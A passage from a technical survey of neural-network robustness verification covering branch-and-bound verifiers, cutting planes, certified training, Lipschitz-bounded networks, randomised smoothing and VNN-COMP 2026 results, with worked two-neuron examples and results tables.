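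The order of the splits matters too. A rule called BaBSR quickly estimates how much splitting each neuron would raise the bound and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching (FSB) uses such estimates to shortlist a few neurons, calculates the bound that would actually result from splitting each one, and picks the neuron with the best bound.

GPUs make it practical to examine many cases. Each case needs the same matrix multiplications with slightly different numbers, so the verifier can process many at once. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on the tool, reports batches of tens of thousands.

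The table shows the effect of these changes on a benchmark of 100 robustness problems for a CIFAR-10 network called Base. The task in each problem is to determine whether one chosen rival class can score higher than the correct class. Problems that reached the one-hour time limit count as 3,600 seconds. The last row adds cutting planes, which are explained below.

| Method | Average time | Average number of cases | Timed out |
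|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs, BaBSR | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| Backward calculation with adjusted slopes | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% |
| Slopes and multipliers, BaBSR | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
| Slopes and multipliers, FSB | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |
| With cutting planes added | 4 s | 2,581 | 0% |

With the same rule for choosing neurons, the verifier with multipliers examined about 500 times as many cases as the one with linear programs, in about a tenth of the time. It took less than a thousandth of a second per case, while the one with linear programs took more than two seconds. Wang and colleagues took the figures in the first two rows from earlier papers, so part of the difference is due to hardware. The gains also vary between networks. On a deeper CIFAR-10 network, adjusted slopes alone cut the average time from 2,751 to 106 seconds.

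Speed on this scale requires a lot of GPU memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that one layer with 262,144 neurons and 4,096 inputs takes up about 4 gigabytes before the verifier stores any bounds. They divided the weights between two GPUs and assembled each layer only when the calculation reached it. On wide networks, this reduced peak memory by 34–39% without changing any bounds. But during branch and bound, most of the memory went to the slopes, which this method does not divide.

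### The convex relaxation barrier

No choice of slopes or multipliers could prove the two-neuron example without a split. For an unstable neuron, the upper line and the two lower lines h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z form a triangle around the ReLU curve. This triangle is the smallest convex set containing the curve, so no linear constraints on that neuron alone can be tighter. But at the input (1, 0), where both neurons output 1, the triangles allow both to output 1.5. That would make the margin −0.5, the same value that linear relaxation gave.

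This limit is called the convex relaxation barrier, a name that *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) credits to Salman and colleagues (2019). It applies to every method that relaxes neurons one at a time, whether the method uses a linear program or a backward calculation. Faster hardware and better optimisation can help a verifier reach the barrier but not pass it.

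Splitting gets past the barrier because a neuron that is definitely on or off needs no triangle. Another way is to add constraints that involve several neurons at once. In the example, every input in the square satisfies

h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1.

The joint constraint h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 holds in all four parts of the square. With both neurons on, the left side is 2x₁, which is at most x₁ + 1 because x₁ is at most 1. With one neuron on, it is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, and neither x₂ nor −x₂ exceeds 1. With both off, it is 0, and x₁ is at least −1. The two separate upper lines gave only h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 2. The joint constraint therefore lowers the upper bound on h₁ + h₂ from 3 to 2, which raises the margin to 0.5 and proves the property without a split.

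Wang and colleagues compared these approaches on networks with convolutional layers, in which each neuron takes its inputs from a small patch of the picture. They used PRIMA as the multi-neuron method. The table shows the share of 1,000 test pictures that each method proved robust. It also shows an upper limit, which is the share for which attacks found no counterexample, because no method can prove a picture robust if a counterexample exists.

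| Network | Linear bounds alone | Multi-neuron constraints | Splitting with multipliers | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small | 15.8% | 59.8% | 72.7% | 73.2% |
| MNIST, large | 71.1% | 77.5% | 79.3% | 80.4% |
| CIFAR-10, small | 35.9% | 44.6% | 46.3% | 48.1% |
| CIFAR-10, large | 42.1% | 48.3% | 51.6% | 55.0% |

Linear bounds alone would make the small MNIST network look very fragile, although it is fairly robust. Splitting corrected nearly all of that underestimate and took about 7 seconds per picture, compared with 42 for PRIMA.

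Semidefinite programming, a more general kind of optimisation, can give tighter relaxations than linear constraints, but it is slow. On another MNIST network, at ε = 0.3, linear bounds alone verified 1% of pictures. Semidefinite programming verified 43.4% but took more than 20 hours per picture, while splitting with multipliers verified 70.5% in about 21 seconds per picture.

### Constraints from a solver and from finished cases

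The joint constraint in the example is a cutting plane, or cut. A cut is a linear inequality that every actual solution satisfies but that excludes some of the extra points a relaxation allows. MILP solvers, which use an on–off variable for each unstable neuron, have long generated cuts automatically. Zhang and colleagues noticed that such a solver could settle some problems on which the fastest neural network verifiers timed out, sometimes without splitting.

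The GCP-CROWN method combines the two kinds of program. A MILP solver runs on the CPU with its own splitting turned off, so it only looks for cuts. Meanwhile, the GPU runs branch and bound and adds each new cut, with its own multiplier, to the backward calculation. The cuts can link neurons in any layers and can include the switches. The verifier works on the easiest cases first, so more cuts are available by the time it reaches the harder ones.

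This change reduced the average time on the Base network from 118 to 4 seconds. Most of the reduction comes from three problems that had timed out, which accounted for 108 of the 118 seconds. The other 97 had averaged about 10 seconds, so a typical problem sped up by much less than the averages suggest. Solving those three still matters, because a timeout leaves a picture without a verdict.

MILP solvers are too slow to produce useful cuts for large networks. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, therefore take cuts from the search itself. Suppose the verifier has finished a case in which neurons 1 and 3 are both off. Any counterexample must then have at least one of them on. With a₁ and a₃ as the two neurons' switches, this becomes the cut

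a₁ + a₃ ≥ 1.

The cut is valid throughout the search, and it can tighten bounds even in cases where neither neuron has been split.

These cuts achieve little when used directly. In the two-neuron network, finishing the case "first off" gives the cut a₁ ≥ 1, but the first neuron is already on in every remaining case. The method, called BICCOS, addresses this in two ways. First, it tries removing splits from a finished case and checks whether the bound is still positive. If a finished case has neurons 1 and 3 off, but neuron 1 being off is enough by itself, the cut a₁ + a₃ ≥ 1 becomes a₁ ≥ 1, which excludes more combinations. Second, it starts several small searches that split on different neurons and share their cuts. In the two-neuron network, a second search that begins with the second neuron would finish "second off" and produce a₂ ≥ 1. Together, the two cuts leave only the case with both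 neurons on.

On a particularly hard-to-verify CIFAR-10 network, cuts from finished cases raised the share of pictures verified from 47.5% to 52.0%. Adding several searches raised it to 52.5%, and also allowing cuts from a MILP solver raised it to 54.5%. On one other benchmark, the extra searches lowered the share from 73.3% to 70.0%.

NeuralSAT, another verifier, also learns from finished cases, using a technique from logic solvers called conflict-driven clause learning. From the case above, it would record the clause "neuron 1 is on or neuron 3 is on". If a later branch turns neuron 1 off, the tool can then set neuron 3 to on without examining the alternative. Zhou and colleagues explain that such a clause only rules out branches that involve its own neurons, while a cut can also raise the bound in branches that have not split those neurons.

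### Removing the part already proved

A negative bound usually still proves the property for part of the perturbation set. In the two-neuron network, linear relaxation gave a lower bound of 0.5 − x₁ on the margin. This is positive wherever x₁ is below 0.5, so any counterexample must have x₁ between 0.5 and 1. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) uses such inequalities to shrink the region the verifier still has to check.

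In the smaller region, both sums lie between −0.5 and 2. The upper line becomes 2(z + 0.5)/2.5, or 0.8z + 0.4, and h₁ + h₂ is at most 1.6x₁ + 0.8. This bound cannot exceed 2.4, so the margin is at least 0.1, and one round of clipping proves the property without any splits.

When the verifier splits neurons, each split also gives an inequality for clipping. If a neuron is on, its sum is at least zero, so the linear upper bound on that sum must be at least zero too, which excludes any inputs where the bound is negative. The simpler version of the method uses these inequalities to shrink the range of each input. A more thorough version applies them directly to the bounds of individual neurons. Earlier verifiers mostly left those bounds unchanged after the first calculation because updating them was too slow. In one example from the paper, repeating the whole calculation took 10 seconds per case,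 while updating stored formulas for a smaller region took 0.3 seconds.

On a benchmark for control systems, the thorough version reduced the number of cases from 142 million to 5.3 million, but the total time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds. On another, it halved the number of cases but nearly doubled the time, because each case took much longer. For large image classifiers, the number of problems solved within the time limit is a better measure. The next table gives that number for two sets of 200 problems, one on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and one on Tiny ImageNet (slightly larger photographs in 200 classes).

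| Method | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes and multipliers | 119 | 135 |
| With BICCOS | 121 | 138 |
| With clipping | 126 | 140 |
| With both | 131 | 144 |
| Upper limit | 168 | 157 |

The BICCOS paper had reported slightly higher totals for its method, 125 and 140. Together, the two additions settle 12 more problems on CIFAR-100 and nine more on Tiny ImageNet, leaving 37 and 13 that might still be provable. The networks in these benchmarks have between 14 and 32 million weights, and cuts from a MILP solver had brought no gain on them. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 version of α,β-CROWN includes slopes, multipliers and both kinds of cut. The clipping method was added to the tool in 2025.

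### Verifying several pictures together

All these methods verify each picture from scratch, although a test set often contains many similar ones. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, verify small groups of pictures together. Merging the pictures' perturbation sets into one region would not work, because even the two closest pictures in the MNIST test set are 0.33 apart in l∞ distance, and a region covering both would include many images near neither.

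Pictures of the same class become more alike in the later layers, so their tool, BaVerLy, combines them there:

1. Run every picture through the network and record which neurons are on. Group pictures of the same class whose on–off patterns differ least.
2. Calculate bounds for each picture separately up to a chosen layer.
3. From that layer on, solve one MILP for the whole group. A switch for each picture ensures that the solver considers one picture's bounds at a time and never a mixture.
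4. If the solver finds no possible counterexample, every picture in the group is robust.
5. If it finds one, the switches identify the picture it belongs to. Verify that picture separately, since the counterexample may be a product of the loose bounds, and continue with the rest of the group.

Grouping pictures by on–off pattern keeps the problem small, because a neuron that is on for one picture and off for another becomes unstable for the group. BaVerLy also learns during the run which group sizes save the most time. Each picture still gets a definite verdict, as it would if verified alone.

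On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times as fast as verifying the images one by one, and up to 4.1 times as fast, which cut the time from 24 hours to 6. The one-by-one baseline was the MILP method that BaVerLy extends, which does not use the fast GPU bounds of α,β-CROWN. Grouping could help less with a verifier that already processes thousands of cases at once.

### Beyond ReLU: transformers

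Transformers, the type of network behind language models and many recent image classifiers, are harder to bound than networks built only from ReLUs and weighted sums. Their attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and they apply softmax, which is curved everywhere. The backward calculation still works if the verifier has a line above and a line below each such function. Splitting is less effective, though. A ReLU split at zero is exactly linear on each side, but a smooth curve is still curved after a split, so each split only reduces the error. The verifier also needs a way to choose where to split, because a smooth curve has no natural split point like the ReLU's zero.

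α,β-CROWN handles such functions with an extension called GenBaB, and clipping works with it because a split at any point still gives a linear inequality. On the competition's vision transformer benchmark, Zhou and colleagues found that clipping raised the share of problems proved from 59% to 61%. The average time for a proved problem fell from 22 to 11 seconds. Attacks had not ruled out any of the remaining 39%, so those pictures may be robust, but the bounds were too loose to prove it in the time allowed.

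## Networks trained or built so that robustness can be proved

The verifiers described so far take the network as given, and they often fail because their bounds on it are too loose. Developers can instead make the network easier to verify. They can include the bounds in its training, build it from layers that cannot amplify a change in their input, or have it classify many noisy copies of each picture and use the most common answer.

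### Why an accurate network is rarely provable

Many accurate networks are not robust, so no verifier can prove that they are. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of ResNet-56, an ordinary image network, around one CIFAR-10 picture. The margin is 10.2 at the picture but falls to zero within an l2 distance of about 0.07, which is the distance produced by changing every colour value by a third of a grey level.

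Adversarial training, which trains a network on pictures altered to fool it, makes the network much more robust but does not make that robustness provable. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained five networks this way. For one of them, on MNIST at ε = 0.1, a standard set of attacks found no counterexample for 98.97% of test pictures. Given 1,000 seconds per picture, α,β-CROWN could not prove this network robust on any of the first ten, and it also proved none for the other four networks. Ten pictures are too few to show that certified accuracy is zero, but a network with a certified accuracy near 99% would be very unlikely to fail on ten in a row.

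Cancellation is part of what makes robustness hard to prove. In the two-neuron network, x₂ cancels when both neurons are on, but interval bounds don't account for this and put the lowest margin at −1.5 instead of 0.5. Suppose we replace the two neurons with a single neuron, h = max(0, 2x₁), and set the margin to 2.5 − h. Interval bounds then give the exact minimum of 0.5, and the label is still A throughout the square. However, the new network's output doesn't depend on x₂. At (0, 3) the original network outputs B and the replacement outputs A, so if B is correct there, we have lost some accuracy by making the proof easier.

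### Putting the bounds into the training

Training adjusts the weights to lower a number called the loss. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy loss,

log(1 + e^(−m₁) + e^(−m₂) + …),

where each m is the correct class's lead over one rival. Larger leads give a smaller loss. To train for robustness, a developer would like to use the loss at the worst picture in the perturbation set, but finding that picture is as hard as verification. An attack gives a value that may be too low, because it can miss the worst picture, and interval bounds give a value that may be too high.

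For the two-neuron network at (0, 0) with a radius of 1, and A as the correct class, the losses are:

| Margin used | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| At the input itself | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| At (1, 1), the worst an attack can find | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Interval bound | −1.5 | 1.70 |

At each training step, interval bound propagation (IBP) calculates intervals for the scores, as a verifier would, and subtracts each rival's highest possible score from the correct class's lowest. It then calculates the interval loss from these worst-case leads and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

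Intervals can become very wide in an untrained network, so developers start with specially scaled weights and often train on ordinary pictures first. They then raise ε gradually from zero to its final value. The trained network's weights make even these crude bounds fairly tight.

Networks trained with linear relaxation usually do worse than those trained with intervals, even though linear relaxation's tighter bounds are closer to the true worst case. Melis and colleagues cite two explanations. One is that tighter bounds can change abruptly as the weights change, which makes the loss hard to reduce in small steps. CROWN's usual rule, for example, gives the lower line a slope of 1 if the neuron's range extends further above zero than below it, and a slope of 0 otherwise. In the two-neuron network, both ranges run from −2 to 2, which is exactly the switching point. A tiny increase in both sums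 moves the lower bound on h₁ + h₂ from 0 to about −2, although the outputs have barely changed.

The other explanation is that interval training changes the network more. It drives the weights towards values for which interval bounds lose little precision at each layer, which training with other bounds does not do. But it can restrict the network too much. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a well-tuned IBP network classified only 67.49% of unaltered test images correctly.

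### Mixing attacks with interval bounds

Newer methods use the interval loss more sparingly. SABR calculates intervals for a small box around an attacked picture instead of the whole perturbation set. MTL-IBP, introduced by De Palma and colleagues in 2024, takes a weighted average of the two losses:

(1 − α) × attack loss + α × interval loss.

This α is different from the slopes in α,β-CROWN. With α = 0.1, the loss in the two-neuron example is 0.9 × 0.47 + 0.1 × 1.70, or about 0.60. The average can fall below the true worst-case loss if the attack misses the worst picture, so it guarantees nothing by itself. A poor training loss can make a network hard to prove robust, but it can't lead to a false proof, because a separate, sound verifier checks the finished network.

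The weight α controls the balance between accuracy and provability. Melis and colleagues lowered it from 0.05 to 0.0005 in a related method on TinyImageNet. Accuracy on unaltered pictures rose as α fell. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but then dropped sharply because the verifier could no longer prove much about the network.

The most recent results are for the six networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained with MTL-IBP for the 2026 competition, the same networks whose timeouts are discussed above. Ladner and colleagues report the figures below. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered pictures classified correctly, and the distance is l∞.

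| Dataset and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | regular | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | regular | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | regular | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

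A faster verifier could raise certified accuracy by at most the share of pictures that timed out. At 2/255 the wide CIFAR-10 network has lower certified accuracy than the regular one, but it might still be more robust. If every picture that timed out is robust, the wide network's true accuracy is 74.6% and the regular network's is 72.6%. At 8/255 the regular network could gain at most 1.3 percentage points, so its low certified accuracy is mainly due to the network, not the verifier.

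Progress at 8/255 has been slow. An IBP network from 2021 had 34.97% certified accuracy and 48.94% standard accuracy there. In the five years since, certified accuracy has risen by about half a point and standard accuracy by about eight points. At 2/255, certified accuracy rose from 52.85% to 66.04% over the same period.

Some reported gains are also smaller than they look. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned old and new methods with the same automated procedure and compared the full range of trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy that each could reach. At 8/255, plain IBP reached 50.98% standard and 35.35% certified accuracy, while MTL-IBP reached 54.18% and 35.27%. Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers commonly choose training settings using the test pictures. With settings chosen on separate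 pictures, the trade-offs at 2/255 were worse for every method, so published figures probably overstate performance on new pictures.

Repeating the training with different random seeds gave standard deviations of up to half a percentage point, so a small improvement is weak evidence that a method is better. Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, trains a provable network to imitate the output probabilities of an adversarially trained one. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet was on average 0.37 percentage points higher than the best earlier results for ReLU networks.

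SortNet did better at 8/255, with a certified accuracy of 40.39% and a standard accuracy of 54.84%. It sorts numbers instead of using ReLU, and its layers cannot increase the l∞ distance between two inputs. At 2/255, however, its certified accuracy was only 56.94%, well below the MTL-IBP network's.

### Limiting how fast the scores can change

The Lipschitz bounds that Leino and colleagues used to decide when a classifier should abstain can also give each input a certified radius. If K is such a bound for the margin under the l2 distance, the label cannot change within a radius of

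margin / K.

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers gives a valid K for the whole network. The constant of a weighted-sum layer is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a vector.

In the two-neuron network, the first layer turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂). The squares of its two outputs add up to 2(x₁² + x₂²), so the layer stretches every vector by exactly √2. ReLU cannot increase a distance, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The last layer adds h₁ and h₂, which stretches distances by at most √2. Multiplying these constants gives √2 × 1 × √2 = 2, so the margin of 2.5 at (0, 0) gives a certified l2 radius of 2.5/2 = 1.25. This radius is exact because the margin reaches zero at (1.25, 0).

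Brau and colleagues state the general result for a network whose whole list of scores has an l2 Lipschitz constant L:

radius = margin / (√2 × L).

The √2 allows for one score falling while another rises. In the two-neuron network, L is also 2, and this formula gives only 0.88 because it allows for a fall in the score of class A, which is actually constant.

The product is usually too high for a deep network, because the direction that one layer stretches most is seldom the one that the next layer stretches most. If each of twenty layers' factors were 1.5 times too high, the product would be more than 3,000 times too high, and the certified radius would be too small by the same factor. Designers therefore prefer orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. Dividing all the weights in the first layer of the two-neuron network by √2 makes that layer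 orthogonal.

There are three main ways to keep the weights orthogonal, or nearly so:

- **Add a penalty to the loss.** The penalty grows as the matrix moves away from orthogonality. This is simple, but the result is only approximate, so the bound of 1 is not guaranteed.
- **Calculate the weights from other numbers.** Training adjusts an unrestricted matrix θ, and the layer uses exp(θ − θᵀ), where θᵀ is θ with its rows and columns swapped. The result is always orthogonal. For a 2×2 matrix, it is a rotation whose angle depends on θ.
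- **Restrict each training step.** The optimiser starts from an orthogonal matrix and multiplies it by a small rotation at every step, so the matrix stays orthogonal throughout.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used the restricted steps in *LipNeXt* to train networks with up to two billion weights. Calculating each rotation exactly would be slow, so they approximated it with the first few terms of a series and corrected the accumulated error once per pass through the training data.

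LipNeXt also needed a replacement for the usual convolutions, which mix neighbouring pixels. Its designers proved that a convolution acting on one channel, with wraparound at the edges, preserves all distances only if it shifts the picture and perhaps reverses its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Instead of ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, it takes the absolute value of some of the numbers, which preserves their size.

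A known Lipschitz constant is not enough, because the margins also have to be large. One suitable loss charges a network whose constant is L for any shortfall in the margin:

max(0, √2 × L × ε − margin).

The loss is zero once the certified radius reaches ε. Other versions smooth this rule or reduce the reward for images that already have more than enough margin, so that training concentrates on the others.

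The table gives LipNeXt's results for the largest network in each setting. The generated pictures come from a diffusion model, which makes new images by removing noise step by step.

| Dataset | Training pictures | Standard accuracy | Certified at l2 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | original | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | original and generated | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
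| CIFAR-100 | original | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | original and generated | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | original | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

These were the best Lipschitz results in the paper's comparison at nearly every radius. The main exception is CIFAR-10 at 108/255 without generated pictures, where an earlier design called AOL reached 49.0%. Both the size of the network and the generated pictures affect certified accuracy. With the network fixed at 256 million weights, adding generated pictures raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 from 73.2% to 79.2%.

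On ImageNet, a much larger dataset of full-size photographs, the biggest LipNeXt had a standard accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 36/255. A version trained for an l2 radius of 1 had a standard accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4%, compared with a certified accuracy of 14.2% for the earlier Lipschitz network in the comparison.

The certificate takes no more computation than an ordinary prediction, but it depends on the Lipschitz constant being right. If the estimate of the constant is too low, the certified radius is too large, as happened with the flawed certifiers mentioned earlier. Brau and colleagues add that LipNeXt is trained with low-precision arithmetic, so rounding throughout the system can affect whether its constant is valid. Standard transformers are also hard to certify this way, because their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz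 constant over all inputs.

### Voting under random noise

Randomised smoothing leaves the original network alone and changes how the system chooses a label. It adds random noise to the picture many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. The noise is Gaussian, with the same standard deviation σ for every pixel value. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight l2 guarantee for this voting classifier. If the winning label gets a share p of all possible votes, and p is above one half, the winner cannot change within a radius of

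σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations. It gives 0 for 50%, 2.33 for 99% and 3.09 for 99.9%.

The case of a flat boundary explains the formula. If a proportion p of the noisy copies falls on one side of the boundary, the original picture is σ × Φ⁻¹(p) away from it. The theorem shows that no other boundary shape gives the voting classifier a smaller safe radius for the same p. Brau and colleagues connect this to the Lipschitz approach. Even if the original network is erratic, Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of l2 distance, so smoothing imposes a Lipschitz limit by adding noise instead of restricting the weights.

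For example, with the two-neuron network at (0, 0) and σ = 0.5, noise changes the label to B mainly by pushing x₁ past 1.25, which is 2.5 standard deviations away. This happens 0.62% of the time, and the corners of the B region add about 0.02%. Class A therefore gets about 99.36% of the votes, and the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.49, or about 1.245. The original network's exact radius is 1.25, but the smoothing certificate applies only to the voting classifier.

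For a real network nobody can calculate p exactly, so the method estimates it:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies to choose the likely winner.
2. Classify a large new set of copies, often 100,000, and count the votes for that winner.
3. Calculate a lower bound on p that holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%.
4. If the bound is above one half, put it into the formula. Otherwise, abstain.

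With 100,000 copies in the two-neuron example, the lower bound on p would typically be about 99.28%, which reduces the radius to 1.22. The confidence applies to each certificate separately, so if a developer certifies 10,000 pictures at 99.9% confidence, up to ten of the certificates could be wrong on average.

The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the 99.9% lower bound on p is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, and the radius is about 3.8σ. A million unanimous votes would raise this only to about 4.3σ. More noise raises the limit but makes the pictures harder to recognise. At σ = 0.25, the noise has a standard deviation of 64 grey levels, and the radius cannot exceed about 0.95 with 100,000 copies.

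An ordinary network classifies such noisy pictures poorly, so early smoothing methods trained the network on them. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) describes denoised smoothing as a practical way to avoid training from scratch. In this method, a separate program, the denoiser, removes most of the noise from each copy before the network classifies it. The guarantee still holds because the theorem applies to the denoiser and the classifier together as one network.

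Diffusion models suit this job because they learn to remove Gaussian noise. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, combined an existing diffusion model with an existing image classifier and trained neither further. On ImageNet they reached a certified accuracy of 71% at an l2 radius of 0.5 and 54% at a radius of 1. LipNeXt's 22.4% is for the same dataset, distance and radius, so smoothing does much better there. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the method, however, because the smoothed classifier benefited from extensive earlier training. Its guarantees are only probabilistic, and each prediction takes thousands of runs of two large networks.

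### Why smoothing struggles with l∞

An l2 guarantee can be converted into an l∞ guarantee, but the guaranteed radius shrinks as pictures get larger. If a picture consists of d numbers and each changes by ε, the l2 distance is ε√d. An l2 radius of r therefore guarantees an l∞ radius of only r/√d. Even for the small network, which has two inputs, a certified l2 radius of 1.25 converts to an l∞ radius of 0.88, although the exact l∞ radius is also 1.25.

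A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, so an l∞ radius of 2/255 requires an l2 radius of 0.43, which smoothing can often provide. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) notes that such conversions have produced state-of-the-art l∞ results. At 8/255, the required l2 radius rises to 1.74 for CIFAR-10 and 12.2 for a 224×224 ImageNet picture, which has 150,528 numbers. Smoothing with 100,000 noisy copies can prove an l2 radius of at most 3.8σ, so the ImageNet radius would require noise with a standard deviation σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the whole range from black to white.

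Choosing another kind of noise does not solve the problem. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved a limit on any noise that guarantees ℓ∞ robustness for every possible base classifier. For a given lead in the vote, the noise on almost every pixel must grow in proportion to ε√d, so it hides the content of a large enough image. A method that uses more information about the network than just its votes could avoid this limit.

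### Choosing between the methods

The next table compares the three approaches. The standard accuracies are for the networks discussed above, with each network's certified radius in brackets.

| | Certified training | Lipschitz-bounded network | Randomised smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual distance | l∞ | l2 | l2 |
| Guarantee | definite, for each picture that a verifier has proved | definite, for each input as it arrives | holds with a chosen confidence |
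| Cost of a prediction | one run | one run | many runs |
| Cost of a certificate | up to 1,000 seconds in the tests above | almost nothing extra | often 100,000 runs |
| Standard accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 83.5% (2/255), 57.2% (8/255) | 92.7% (36/255) | – |
| Standard accuracy, ImageNet | – | 57.0% (36/255), 41.0% (1) | 77% (1) |

Percentages in different columns can't be ranked against each other because the distances differ. LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 81.7% on CIFAR-10 at an l2 distance of 36/255, while the MTL-IBP network has 66.04% at an l∞ distance of 2/255. Neither guarantee implies the other, because each limit allows changes that the other forbids. If all 3,072 numbers in a picture change equally, the l2 limit allows only 0.65 grey levels each, less than the smallest step an 8-bit picture can store. The l∞ limit lets all of them change by two levels, which can add up to an l2 distance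 of 111/255. But the l2 limit lets a single number change by 36 levels, which the l∞ limit forbids.

The choice also depends on when the system needs the certificate. A verifier that takes minutes per picture can assess a test set before release, but only a much faster method, such as a Lipschitz certificate, can check live camera images. Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to verify their selected MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. A limit of 100 seconds reduced this to 208 hours and left the best trade-offs unchanged. They recommend that researchers aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of running verifiers ever longer to complete the last few proofs.

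### Is the lost accuracy unavoidable?

Networks built for provable robustness usually classify fewer unaltered pictures correctly, and researchers disagree about whether this loss is avoidable. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which it is unavoidable. Each example has one strong feature that matches the label, say, 95% of the time, and many weak features that are each only slightly correlated with the label. Together the weak features identify the label almost perfectly, but a small l∞ change can reverse all of them. A classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered examples has to rely on the weak features, so its accuracy under attack cannot exceed 19%.

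The disagreement is largely about whether real pictures resemble the constructed problem, in which small changes can make examples of one class look like typical examples of the other. Yang and colleagues' measurements, described earlier, suggest that an accurate and robust classifier exists for the usual datasets. But training may not be able to find it from the available pictures, and its robustness may be hard to prove.

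Making a network's robustness provable can itself reduce both its standard accuracy and its resistance to attacks. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Melis and colleagues' adversarially trained network had a standard accuracy of 73.55%, and the attacks found no counterexample for 41.99% of test pictures. The provable network that learned from it had the same architecture, but its standard accuracy was about 20 points lower, at 53.69%, and the share of pictures that withstood the attacks fell to 36.69%. On MNIST, the same step lowered standard accuracy by less than one point.

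Results on what Lipschitz networks can represent suggest that this drawback is not inherent in the guarantee. Brau and colleagues describe proofs that suitable networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can approximate any function with that constant as closely as desired. The proofs cover networks with a single output, which is enough for two classes, but the general case is still open. They do not establish how large the network must be or how much data it needs.

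A shortage of training data seems to account for much of the loss in accuracy. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 study in which doubling the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy. Training on generated images raised both standard and certified accuracy for LipNeXt, which could not have happened if the two were strictly opposed at these radii.

The evidence is less encouraging at 8/255, where certified accuracy is around 35–40%, while the best network from Bartoldson and colleagues withstood attacks on 74% of pictures. The flaw they identified in the specification is too small to explain this gap. Most of it must come from the limits of current training and proof methods, or from counterexamples that the attacks missed.

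## What verifiers can prove in 2026, and how often they are wrong

The annual verification competition VNN-COMP is the best guide to what verifiers can do, because its organisers run every tool themselves on machines of equal cost. Ladner and colleagues list 13 tools for 2026, compared with the seven that Kaulen and colleagues ranked in 2025. The main ranking covers the regular track, the benchmarks that at least half the participants voted to include. In 2026 this track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems.

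A tool earns ten points for each correct "proved" or "violated" and nothing for "unknown" or a timeout. An incorrect answer costs 150 points, which cancels out 15 correct ones. The organisers then rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. The top five tools were:

| Tool | Score | Proved | Violated | Solved in total | Penalised answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 1 |
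| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 1,991 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN, which also won in 2025, solved 94% of the problems.

### A runner-up written by an AI agent

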